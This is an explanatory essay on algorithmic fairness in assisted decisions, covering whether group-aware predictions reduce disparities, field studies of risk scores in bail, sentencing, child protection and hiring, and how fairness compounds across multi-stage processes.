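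With each profile, participants saw the average score for one of three groups of earlier test-takers: all of them, those in the same age range, or those with the same age range and education. For each group, some participants saw an average for men and women together and others saw one for the test-taker's own gender, which makes six conditions. In the preregistration, Gillis and colleagues predicted that gender-specific averages would raise the guesses for women relative to those for men. Such a change would narrow the gap only if the guesses for women started out lower.

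Women had done better than men overall. But the men in the original group of 396 test-takers were more likely to have a four-year college degree, and the researchers had chosen profiles that balanced the genders on age and education, so they analysed the guesses in two ways.

The first analysis used profiles weighted to match the original test-takers. With gender-blind averages, participants guessed on average that men had done better. With gender-specific averages, the difference between their guesses for men and women was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is consistent with the model, in which information about groups reduces a disparity that began with a mistaken belief.

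The second analysis used the balanced profiles without weights. Participants given gender-blind averages scored men and women similarly. Gender-specific averages led participants to rate women higher than men, which widened the absolute gap but brought it closer to the true gap.

An invented example shows how the same guesses can produce both results. Suppose participants with gender-blind averages guess 4 correct answers for every graduate and 3 for everyone else. Gender-specific averages show that female graduates do better than this, so participants raise their guess for them to 4.5. Suppose also that 60% of the men and 40% of the women among the original test-takers are graduates, while in the balanced set half of the men and half of the women are.

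| Average guess | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix, gender-blind | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Original mix, gender-specific | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Balanced mix, gender-blind | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Balanced mix, gender-specific | 3.5 | 3.75 |

The participants in this example don't know that a degree goes with a larger advantage for women than for men, but none of them thinks a woman will do worse than a man with the same education. Gillis and colleagues interpret their own results similarly. Their participants seemed to misunderstand how age and education relate to maths scores for each gender, rather than to mark women down.

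The theorems concern people with the same features. The balanced analysis comes closer to comparing such people, and it found no exaggerated gap for information to correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people learn from group-specific averages, but much weaker evidence for the disparity reversal theorem. It also used online participants who had little at stake and knew what each average covered.

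Gillis and colleagues call the results preliminary. The latest public version of their paper dates from September 2023, and Stanford GSB's *Jann Spiess* page does not list it among Spiess's journal articles. In the abstract of a June 2025 talk, Gillis and colleagues describe a model that includes preferences as well as beliefs, and conclude that excluding group information may fail to reduce disparities and "may even increase them in certain contexts".

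### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption of Bayesian updating matters because the recruiter has to understand that a group-blind prediction is an average over both groups. A recruiter who doesn't understand this might take the midpoint between the prediction and their own estimate. Under-reaction alone doesn't undermine the argument. If the recruiter gave the group-aware prediction a weight of only one-half, the disparity would still fall from 8 to 5.

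With a group-blind prediction of 50, this person would lower their estimate from 54 to 52 for group A and raise it from 46 to 48 for group B. The disparity would be 4, compared with 5 from splitting the difference with group-aware predictions. The group-blind prediction would also be more accurate, with an expected loss of 101.6 against 103.5. So a recruiter who misreads the prediction can undo both reversals, and few employers explain to recruiters what a score averages over.

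More recent work tries to rely less on the assumption that people update their beliefs perfectly. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin, 2024) develops a method for designing recommendations without restrictive assumptions about how people respond to them. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes showing people a few broad categories, with carefully chosen boundaries, instead of a precise score, because cognitive biases can prevent AI predictions from improving decisions. Neither approach gives a general reason to prefer group-blind or group-aware predictions, since the better choice depends on the errors made by the people using them.

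Prejudice differs from mistaken belief. The recruiter in the model wants accurate estimates but has the facts wrong. Another recruiter might know that the groups average 51 and 49 but, out of favouritism, add 3 points for group A and subtract 3 for group B. Without a prediction, the two would make identical estimates. A group-aware prediction would reduce the first recruiter's disparity from 8 to 3 but leave the second's at 8. An employer who sees only a disparity of 8 can't tell which kind of recruiter it has hired, but it could find out by giving the recruiter better information and seeing whether the estimates change.

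The training data also have to be accurate. Suppose the company's records came from supervisors who overrated group A and underrated group B by 4 points each. The records would show averages of 55 and 45, a gap of 10 when the true gap is 2. A recruiter who trusted these records would raise their estimate of the gap from 8 to 9.7, and the expected loss would be about 118, compared with 110.7 for the group-blind prediction. Group-aware predictions reduce the disparity only if the recorded gap is smaller than the gap the decision-maker already believes exists. In criminal justice, where arrests are used as a proxy for offences, nobody may know whether this condition holds.

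Whether there is a reversal at all depends on how one measures fairness. Gillis and colleagues count any difference between people with the same features as disparity, so the ideal is 0. Someone who wants equally accurate treatment would instead measure the distance from the true gap of 2. By that standard, the group-aware prediction is better under both automation and assistance, so there is no reversal. Under automation it is right on average, while the group-blind prediction is off by 2. Under assistance it is off by 1, while the group-blind prediction is off by 6. Whether the experiment's balanced result was good depends on the same choice of measure, since gender-specific averages made the guesses less equal but more accurate.

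Finally, the model treats an estimate as the decision. Many decisions are yes or no, and a smaller gap in estimates may not change any of them. If the recruiter hires everyone with an estimate of at least 50, all of group A and none of group B are hired, whether the estimates are 54 and 46 or 51.5 and 48.5. With a cut-off of 47, the group-aware prediction would get group B hired too, because it raises their estimate from 46 to 48.5.

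### Why one might still leave group membership out

In their model, Gillis and colleagues evaluate predictions by the disparity and accuracy of the resulting decisions. They mention only briefly the many objections to using group membership that concern other things. Some of these objections are legal. American law generally forbids lenders and employers to treat people differently because of their race or sex, and a tool that scores a woman differently from an otherwise identical man is open to that complaint. An employer could not easily defend the tool by saying that the recruiter would have been more biased without it.

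There are also moral objections. The lower score for an applicant from group B reflects how other members of the group performed, which may be the result of past discrimination. People can also learn a stereotype from official figures on group differences, as the recruiter who had believed there was no gap did. These objections are weaker when the decision-maker already holds a worse stereotype, because a group-blind prediction does not stop them from judging the applicant by group. But an organisation needs evidence about what its staff believe before it can rely on that argument.

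An organisation can sometimes avoid the dilemma by hiding group membership from the decision-maker too. In the model, a recruiter who read anonymous files would have to give the same estimate to everyone with the same features, so the disparity would be 0. This is practical for written applications if the files contain no other clues to group membership, but not for a judge who sees the defendant in court.

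### Fair classification and fair use

A developer might instead try to make the score satisfy equalized odds and hope that the decisions will too. They will if the decision-maker uses only the score. Computer scientists Andrew Morgan and Rafael Pass ask what happens when a rational decision-maker also sees the person's group.

In *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, Morgan and Pass (2017) define two properties of a classifier. It gives "fair treatment" if it nearly satisfies equalized odds. It has "rational fairness" if, whatever the decision-maker's goals, ignoring group membership works nearly as well as using it. They prove that a classifier can have both properties only in two cases they call trivial, when the groups' base rates are nearly equal or when the recorded features reveal each person's outcome with certainty.

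The conflict is visible with a score that flags 80% of the people who would have a new arrest and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds. Bayes' rule gives the odds of an arrest for a flagged person:

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid\text{flag})}{P(Y=0\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid Y=1)}{P(\text{flag}\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first factor on the right is 4 for both groups because their error rates are equal. If the base rate p is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, the odds for a flagged person are 4 to 1 in group A (a risk of 80%) and 1 to 1 in group B (a risk of 50%). A judge who detains anyone with a risk above 60% will detain the flagged defendants from group A and release those from group B.

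The proof uses the same reasoning. If the same output corresponds to different risks in the two groups, Morgan and Pass construct a choice between a safe option and a risky one in which the decision-maker gains by treating the groups differently. Removing that incentive requires the output to correspond to nearly the same risk in both groups. This requirement leads to the conflict Chouldechova found between equal predictive values and equal error rates, which Morgan and Pass extend to scores with more than two levels.

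The result also covers approximate fairness, but only within narrow limits. With Broward's base rates of 51% and 39%, no score can both keep the chances of each output within 6% of each other across the groups, in relative terms, and ensure that a decision-maker never gains more than about 1% by using race. This version of the theorem does not rule out scores with somewhat larger imbalances.

Unlike the recruiter who overestimated the gap, the judge in this example has accurate beliefs, yet still treats the groups differently. Better information would not remove this difference, because it results from using accurate information correctly. A designer who expects such a judge has a reason to prefer scores that mean the same risk in every group, even if error rates then differ between groups. If the law forbids the judge to consider race, and the judge obeys and relies only on the score, the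 argument for equalized odds is stronger again. But the judge would then detain people in group B whose actual risk is 50%, even though the rule is meant to detain only people whose risk is above 60%.

### When advice changes what the decision-maker wants

So far we have considered only how a prediction affects decisions by changing what someone believes. A judge may also dislike contradicting an official recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) add this dislike to a model of algorithm-assisted decisions in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*.

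Suppose a judge gives a weight of 3 to detaining a defendant who would not have offended, and a weight of 7 to releasing one who goes on to offend. Detention is then the better choice when the risk of offending exceeds 3/(3 + 7), or 30%. Now suppose an algorithm recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and a crime follows, newspapers will report that the judge ignored a warning. The judge gives this an additional weight of 5, so the threshold falls to 3/(3 + 7 + 5), or 20%. Because of the recommendation, the judge jails a defendant whose risk is 25% on all the evidence, including the algorithm's.

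McLaughlin and Spiess give two kinds of reason to expect this behaviour. The first is institutional. Doctors can be sued for departing from accepted practice, and a hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire who did well on the test. The pressure is often lopsided, because a judge who detains a harmless person is never proved wrong. The second is psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they may measure both from the recommended action.

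In this model, stronger reluctance makes people follow recommendations more often and decide worse, because they discard information that the algorithm lacks. Advice can even lead to worse decisions than no advice. Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining 50 defendants with a 25% risk, and the judge could have assessed them just as well alone. On the judge's original scale, releasing them gives a loss of 87.5, from 12.5 expected offences, while detaining them gives a loss of 112.5, from 37.5 needless detentions. The recommendation added no information and made the outcome worse. A purely Bayesian judge who interpreted the advice correctly would never do worse with it than without it.

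As a remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm recommend an action only when following the recommendation is very likely to improve on the unassisted decision, and otherwise return a neutral answer. If decision-makers do not mind departing from a neutral answer, the recommendations can always be designed so that the resulting decisions are at least as good as those of the human alone and of the algorithm alone. Withholding risk scores in the middle of the range can also help, even though it gives the judge less information.

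Their model does not include protected groups, but it has implications for them. If an algorithm recommends detention more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same true risk, a larger share of the black defendants face the 20% threshold instead of the 30% one. A court could then apply a stricter standard to black defendants even if its judges are unprejudiced, assess risk correctly, and all respond to recommendations in the same way.

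Reluctance to depart from a prediction also weakens the case for group-aware predictions. A recruiter who never departs from the prediction produces the same disparities as automation, 0 with the group-blind prediction and 2 with the group-aware one. A recruiter who updates freely produces disparities of 8 and 3, respectively. Most people are probably somewhere in between, so an employer has to know both what its staff believe and how far they defer to predictions to tell which kind of prediction will reduce the disparity in their decisions.

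## What happened when people were given algorithmic advice

Researchers have observed judges, social workers and recruiters using predictions in their work. The predictions narrowed the gaps between groups in some places and widened them in others. A simple calculation shows how both can happen.

Suppose judges follow a tool in some share of cases, picked without regard to the details, and otherwise decide as they would have alone. For group g, let c be the share of cases in which they follow the tool, h the share of defendants they would detain alone, and t the share the tool would detain. Judges with the tool then detain

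$$(1-c_g)\,h_g+c_g\,t_g.$$

The table gives three invented cases. Each cell has the figure for group A, then the figure for group B.

| | Detained by judges alone | Detained by the tool alone | How often judges follow the tool | Detained by judges with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool more even than the judges | 50%, 70% | 40%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 45%, 60% |
| Tool less even than the judges | 50%, 50% | 40%, 60% | 50%, 50% | 45%, 55% |
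| Judges follow it more for group A | 50%, 50% | 30%, 30% | 80%, 40% | 34%, 42% |

When the tool's advice is more even across groups than the judges' decisions, the gap between groups falls from 20 points to 15. When it is less even, a gap of 10 points appears where there was none. A perfectly even tool can also create a gap, here 8 points, if judges follow its advice more often for one group.

If judges follow the tool equally often for both groups, the gap in their final decisions always falls between the gap they would produce alone and the tool's. But people choose which advice to follow, and someone who knows things the tool doesn't can sometimes do better than either the tool or their own unaided judgment.

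### Judges, blame and leniency

Courts often introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed the decisions, but Kentucky introduced them separately. The state has scored defendants since 1976. From March 2011, the score was the sum of points from 12 questions. A new charge while another case was pending, for example, added 7 points. Judges saw only whether the defendant was rated low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24).

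In June 2011 the state legislature recommended that judges not require defendants at low or moderate risk to post money bail to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that 90% of cases were in these two categories just before the change, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below the high-risk line with those just above it. Other things also differed at that line, so Albright subtracted the difference before June 2011 from the difference afterwards. Lenient decisions rose by around 40% for defendants just below the line, and by 50% for all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

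Part of this increase may have come from judges who had been ignoring the risk category, which the new law also required them to consider. Albright estimated how many had ignored it by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the category changes but the recommendation does not. Judges seemed to have used the categories in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for this, Albright attributes an increase of 30 to 40% near the high-risk line to the recommendation alone. Earlier versions of the paper gave 50%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with a minor charge and no risk factors, whose category could have given judges little new information.

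These results support McLaughlin and Spiess's idea that a recommendation can change what a decision-maker wants as well as what they believe. After June 2011, if a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could share the blame with the legislature. Albright cites similar evidence from US immigration detention, where Hausman found that release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the cause is less clear.

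Kentucky's judges still often departed from the algorithmic advice. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), put the increase in release without money bail at 10 to 15 percentage points, which suggests that more than half of the defendants whom the legislature wanted released this way still had to pay bail.

The 2024 draft also found that the recommendations helped black defendants less than white defendants with the same score. The main reason was that judges with more black defendants were less likely to change their decisions. Suppose one judge sees 900 white and 100 black defendants and raises the share of lenient decisions from 30% to 50% for both groups. Another sees 500 of each and raises it from 30% to 35% for both. Across the two courts, 45% of white defendants and 38% of black defendants now get a lenient decision, even though neither judge treats the groups differently. Albright thought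 judges in more racially mixed places might have felt the recommendation gave them less political cover. The racial result was no longer in the paper's abstract by April 2025, so it deserves less weight than the main finding.

Political cover may also explain why sentences for sex offenders fell in Virginia after courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted longer sentences for dangerous offenders. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence, while a low score had no formal effect. But Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges became more lenient with sex offenders who had low scores, which reduced sentences for the group overall. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends hurts a judge more than jailing someone who would not have.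 A low score may have protected judges from attack if someone they treated leniently reoffended.

For nonviolent offenders, a low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison. People who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of those who qualified. Total incarceration did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

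Judges departed from the scores systematically. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac compared the outcomes of young defendants, relative to older ones, with those in a simulation where judges always followed the score's recommendation.

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Judges using the score | Judges always following it (simulated) |
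|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Selective overriding means departing from advice more often for one group than for another. It helped many young people in Virginia but may have harmed black defendants. In the courts where the scores seemed to have most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants with high scores than with black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities in sentences grew in those courts, partly because of this difference in leniency and partly because black defendants already had higher scores.

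Statewide, the 2019 paper found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for black defendants. Always following the scores might have widened the racial gap slightly, but that result was not robust either. The abstract of the published article, which has the same title (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), keeps the result about youth and adds that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration, but it no longer mentions race. The wider gap in the most responsive courts is therefore best treated as provisional, especially since the researchers chose those courts by how strongly their judges appeared to respond.

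### A default in Allegheny County

A Kentucky judge could reject a recommendation without asking anyone. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, made the advice harder to refuse.

When someone in Allegheny County reports that a child may be neglected, a county call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, the screener has run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with this decision. The tool uses county records, including those of the courts, the jail and the child protection service, but not race. It predicts the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will remove the child from home within two years. The screener sees a score from 1 to 20, unless the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or under. In that case, the screener sees only a high-risk notice, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.

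*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the tool came into use. About half involved a black child. The table shows how much more often reports led to an investigation or a removal when the child was black than when the child was white.

| | Gap before the tool | Change with the tool |
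|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all reports | 10.9 points | −3.3 |
| Investigation, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | about 9 points | −6.0 |
| Removal within three months | 3.7 points | −1.9 |

In the simplest comparison, the investigation rate fell by 4.0 percentage points for reports about black children and by 0.7 for reports about white children. The gap narrowed mainly because the county investigated fewer black families. Among the highest-scoring reports, however, investigations became more common, as the county intended, and the racial gap shrank most. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the default left less room for human bias. In later years the gap across all reports partly returned, but the reduction among the highest-scoring reports lasted. Individual screeners also became more alike. Several had shown large racial gaps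 before the tool was introduced, and fewer did afterwards.

Screeners do not seem to have started missing serious cases as the gap narrowed, a change that could have harmed children. The share of reports that screeners turned away but that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for black children.

These results call for caution because the county introduced the tool everywhere at once, so other changes at the time could have contributed. To account for this when studying removals, the researchers used reports of abuse as a comparison, since state law requires the county to investigate all of them whatever their score. They estimated that the removal gap fell by 1.7 points, but this result was significant only at the 10% level.

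Placement in foster care is also a questionable measure of maltreatment. The researchers estimate that the unwarranted disparity in investigations, meaning the gap among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, fell from around 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. But they counted a child as maltreated if the child entered foster care within six months. If the county removes black children too readily, that bias affects both the score and the evaluation of the score.

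Finally, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the development of the tool, which is a reason to want more studies by outsiders. That doesn't make the results wrong, and an independent evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince in 2019 also found smaller racial disparities.

The gap would probably not have narrowed further if screeners had always followed the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) estimated that the tool alone would have produced a racial gap of 20% in investigations, compared with 9% in screeners' actual decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use the tool without people. Still, the two results are compatible, because the tool could have made screeners more even-handed than before even if relying on it alone would have produced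 a larger gap.

A technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores for a time, which gave researchers another way to see what the screeners contributed. De-Arteaga and co-authors found in 2020 that screeners were less likely to go along with the tool when its score was wrong. Screeners with severe automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when it is wrong, would have followed the incorrect scores as readily as the correct ones.

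The screeners had read the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they had some chance of noticing when a score made no sense. By contrast, Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which found that when officials miscalculated the recommended sentence, the error changed the sentence the judge gave.

### Workers who knew more than the score

Private information, meaning information that people have and the tool lacks, was central to an experiment in one of Colorado's largest counties. Child protection workers there meet in teams of about five to decide which reports to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, randomized which households' risk scores the teams could see. The trial included 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022.

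The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted removal from home. It relied mostly on the family's history with the child protection service and didn't use the new allegation. Workers could see the allegation and could also look up nearly everything that went into the score. The teams didn't have to consult the score, but they did in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

To find out whether children were safer, Grimon and Mills linked the cases to hospital records from across the state. Children in the group without scores had an average of 0.166 later hospital admissions involving an injury. The average was 21% lower when the score was available, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

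Workers with the score seem to have chosen better among families whose scores were similar. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Investigators found injuries in 6% of the children they visited when teams had no score, and in about 11% when teams had one. Grimon and Mills also analysed the meeting notes and found that teams with the score more often used words like "new", "prior" and "immediate". They suggest that the score summarised the family's past, so workers could spend their time on what had changed.

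The evidence that the score reduced disparities is promising but weak. Without the score, black, Hispanic, poor and female children suffered more harm than other children. These gaps were 50 to 80% smaller with the score, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a software command.

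They also found that, among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate black children than other children. Teams with access investigated both groups at similar rates. This is a very large change, but the trial had only 170 black children, and some of the groups being compared may have had as few as 23. The result fits the idea that information corrects exaggerated beliefs. Since the score left out race, it would have worked by giving teams information about the particular family instead of about black families in general.

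State law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history, so Grimon and Mills could not test letting the score decide alone. They estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where workers had made the same choice as this rule, Grimon and Mills knew the outcome. Where workers had investigated a child whom the rule would have skipped, Grimon and Mills assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. For the remaining children, whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of assumed benefits from an investigation.

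Even with these generous assumptions, the rule did no better for children than workers did when they had the score. Following it would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score. In this county, as in Allegheny, people with the tool seem to have been more even-handed than people or the tool alone.

An invented example shows how that is possible. Suppose 100 black and 100 white families are reported, and 20 in each group need a visit. Without a score, workers visit those 40 families plus 10 black families whose reports sound alarming but who have no worrying history. The score alone flags the same 40 plus 15 other black families, who have long records because the county has often investigated them. Black families would therefore get 10 more visits than white families if workers decided alone, and 15 more if the score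 did. Workers who visit only when both the report and the history are worrying will visit 20 families in each group, because their mistakes and the tool's were about different families.

This depends on the tool being good at something the workers are bad at, and on the workers knowing what it leaves out. Grimon and Mills suggest that the county helped by keeping the allegation out of the score, which reminded workers that they had something to add. Deciding in teams may also have helped, since some gaps shrank more in bigger teams, though the county didn't assign team sizes at random.

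A second randomised trial suggests that workers can also benefit from following the score more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

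Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. This is encouraging, but weaker than evidence that the disparities stayed the same. The drop in later reports is harder to interpret than a drop in injuries would be, because reports depend on who makes them and why. In the Colorado trial, repeat reports fell by only 5%, which was not statistically significant, even though hospital visits suggested that children were safer.

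### Biased advice in experiments and hiring

Online experiments, in which people usually know nothing about a case beyond what is on the screen, have had less encouraging results. In an early and influential one, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked members of the public to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. Their predictions were worse than those of the score alone. Seeing the score also led participants to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

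In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and co-authors had 528 people choose between job candidates of different races with similar qualifications, and simulated an AI system that favoured one race. Participants given no advice or unbiased advice picked candidates of each race at equal rates. Those given biased advice favoured the same group as the system up to 90% of the time.

This experiment is strong evidence that people will follow biased advice, and that having a person make the final decision is not enough to prevent discrimination. But its conditions were almost ideal for producing automation bias. Because the candidates were equally good, participants gave up nothing by deferring and could not discover that the system was wrong about anyone, whereas a recruiter who can see that the recommended candidate is worse has a reason to object.

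*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose from AI-generated lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but not in those where people had strong preferences.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning about the tool's bias could help. They asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole to imaginary prisoners, using profiles built from Broward County's COMPAS data so that criminal history was unrelated to race or sex. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart that supposedly showed how biased the AI was. There was no real AI. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the charts were made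 from random numbers.

Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. The researchers also measured the absolute difference between races in each participant's false positive rate, which is how often the participant denied parole to people who would not reoffend. The average difference was much smaller with the charts, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer.

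A problem with this is that small samples produce large gaps by chance, and participants made only 8 decisions alone, compared with 16 with a recommendation and 32 with a chart. In the 8 decisions made alone, each participant saw only two people of each race who would not reoffend, so a single decision could change the gap by 50 points. The last column of the table shows the average gap for someone who decides every case by tossing a coin and therefore has no racial bias.

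| Condition | Decisions | Average racial gap in false positive rates | Average gap from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 39.6 points | 37.5 points |
| Recommendation | 16 | 19.8 points | 27.3 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 17.0 points | 19.6 points |

The coin's gap shrinks almost as much as the participants' did. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the number of decisions had no significant effect, but these figures suggest that this number could explain most of their result. The charts may still work, but testing them would require the same number of decisions in every condition.

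Professional recruiters have more information to draw on, and Kaya and Bogers studied them at work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has shown them a list of candidates before they search, which they can use or skip. The system learned from how earlier candidates had responded when recruiters contacted them. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

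Kaya and Bogers compared how often qualified men and women were selected, which is a form of conditional statistical parity. By this measure, the system's lists were less fair than the candidates recruiters found on their own. Results were fairest when recruiters looked at the recommended list and then searched for more candidates. The benefit extended to the later search, so it didn't come only from removing bad recommendations.

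This is the opposite of what Wilson and co-authors found, and the setting may explain why. Jobindex hides names, photos, birth dates and gender from recruiters, so they could not easily favour men or women directly. They also had search tools, experience and feedback from candidates, which gave them the means and a reason to look beyond the list. However, Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced colleagues with a good one, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

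The Danish results also have a serious limitation, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. If they looked mainly for jobs where a gender-balanced list was easy to produce, recruiters who used the recommendations would appear fairer even if the recommendations had no effect on them.

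## Why fair steps can add up to an unfair series of decisions

Recruiters at Jobindex only choose whom to contact about a vacancy. Candidates must then get an interview and an offer. Each decision could pass a fairness test while the hiring process as a whole fails it. Computer scientists use the term "composition" for several decisions that together determine what happens to a person.

### How gaps build up

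Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of another group's. Suppose 2,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs at a large company.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed, of all applicants | 800 (40%) | 680 (34%) | 85% |
| Hired, of those interviewed | 400 (50%) | 289 (42.5%) | 85% |
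| Hired, of all applicants | 400 (20%) | 289 (14.5%) | 72% |

Each stage passes the rule, but the two together fail it because their ratios multiply. A third stage at 85% would bring the overall ratio down to 61%. To be sure of reaching 80% overall, a two-stage process would need a ratio of about 89% at each stage, and a three-stage process about 93%.

Measured in percentage points, the gap falls slightly, from 6 at the interview stage to 5.5 at the end, because few people in either group are hired. An employer could therefore report a narrowing gap even though group B's relative chances got worse.

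A gap can also appear when both groups pass every test at the same rate. Suppose a job requires passing two tests, and half of each group passes each test. In group A, the same people pass both. In group B, the results are unrelated, so half of those who pass the first test also pass the second. Then 50% of group A qualifies, but only 25% of group B. If passing either test were enough, 75% of group B would qualify, compared with 50% of group A.

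In general, the share who pass both tests is

$$P(\text{pass both})=p_1p_2+\operatorname{Cov}(T_1,T_2),$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates, and T₁ and T₂ are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The covariance is 0.25 in group A and 0 in group B, and nobody can work it out from the pass rates.

An analyst would notice the problem by comparing pass rates on the second test only among people who passed the first, which are 100% and 50%. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) takes this approach to a hiring process run by language-model agents, in which a screening committee passes candidates to an executive committee. It measures the gap in screening pass rates separately from the gap in hiring rates among those who passed.

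### When fair stages make a fair whole

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) worked out in *Fair Pipelines* when fairness carries over from one stage to the next. They use a flexible version of equal opportunity, in which suitable people from a minority have at least 1 + ε times the majority's chance of success. If the interview stage meets this standard with a factor of 1 + ε and the hiring stage with a factor of 1 + δ, the whole process meets it with a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ). So if both stages give suitable people from the minority at least an equal chance (ε and δ are zero), the whole process does too.

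The proof only has to multiply the chances at each stage. For suitable people in group g,

$$P(\text{hired}\mid g)=P(\text{interviewed}\mid g)\times P(\text{hired}\mid\text{interviewed},g).$$

This requires that nobody is hired without an interview, which is usually true. It also requires both stages to be fair to the same people, those who would be good at the job. This is much less likely, because whoever chooses the interviewees may be looking for good résumés instead.

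Suppose a majority and a minority group each have 100 applicants who would do the job well. In the majority, 80 have good résumés, but in the minority only 50 do, because fewer had help writing one. The company interviews everyone with a good résumé and hires half of the suitable people it interviews from each group. Each stage gives equal opportunity by its own standard, yet the company hires 40 of the suitable majority applicants and only 25 of the suitable minority applicants. Bower and colleagues note that their assumption makes most sense when a single organisation controls both stages.

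### Colleges and advertisers

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) study individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of each outcome. More precisely, the difference between two people's chances must not exceed the distance between them on an agreed measure, such as academic ability.

Most students need only one college place, so what matters is the chance of getting in somewhere. If two students have chances p and q at each of two colleges that decide independently, the difference between their chances of at least one offer is

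$$\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]-\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]=(p-q)(2-p-q).$$

If two students have chances of 20% and 10% at each of two colleges, the gap between them grows from 10 points at each college to 17 points for getting into at least one. With chances of 70% and 60%, it shrinks to 7. The gap can't grow if both students have at least an even chance at each college, because it is multiplied by 2 minus the sum of their chances at one college, which is then at most 1. Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that adding a fair college to a fair set of colleges keeps the system fair if every student already has at least an even chance of a place somewhere and at least an even chance at the new college. This is reassuring for students applying to colleges that admit most people, but not for those applying to selective colleges.

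Tests that compare groups can give a false alarm here. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance at each of two colleges, while half of group A is certain to get in and half has a 50% chance. The groups have equal admission rates at each college, but 94% of group B and 88% of group A get at least one offer. This gap appears even though no two students differ more in their chances of getting at least one offer than in their chances at a single college.

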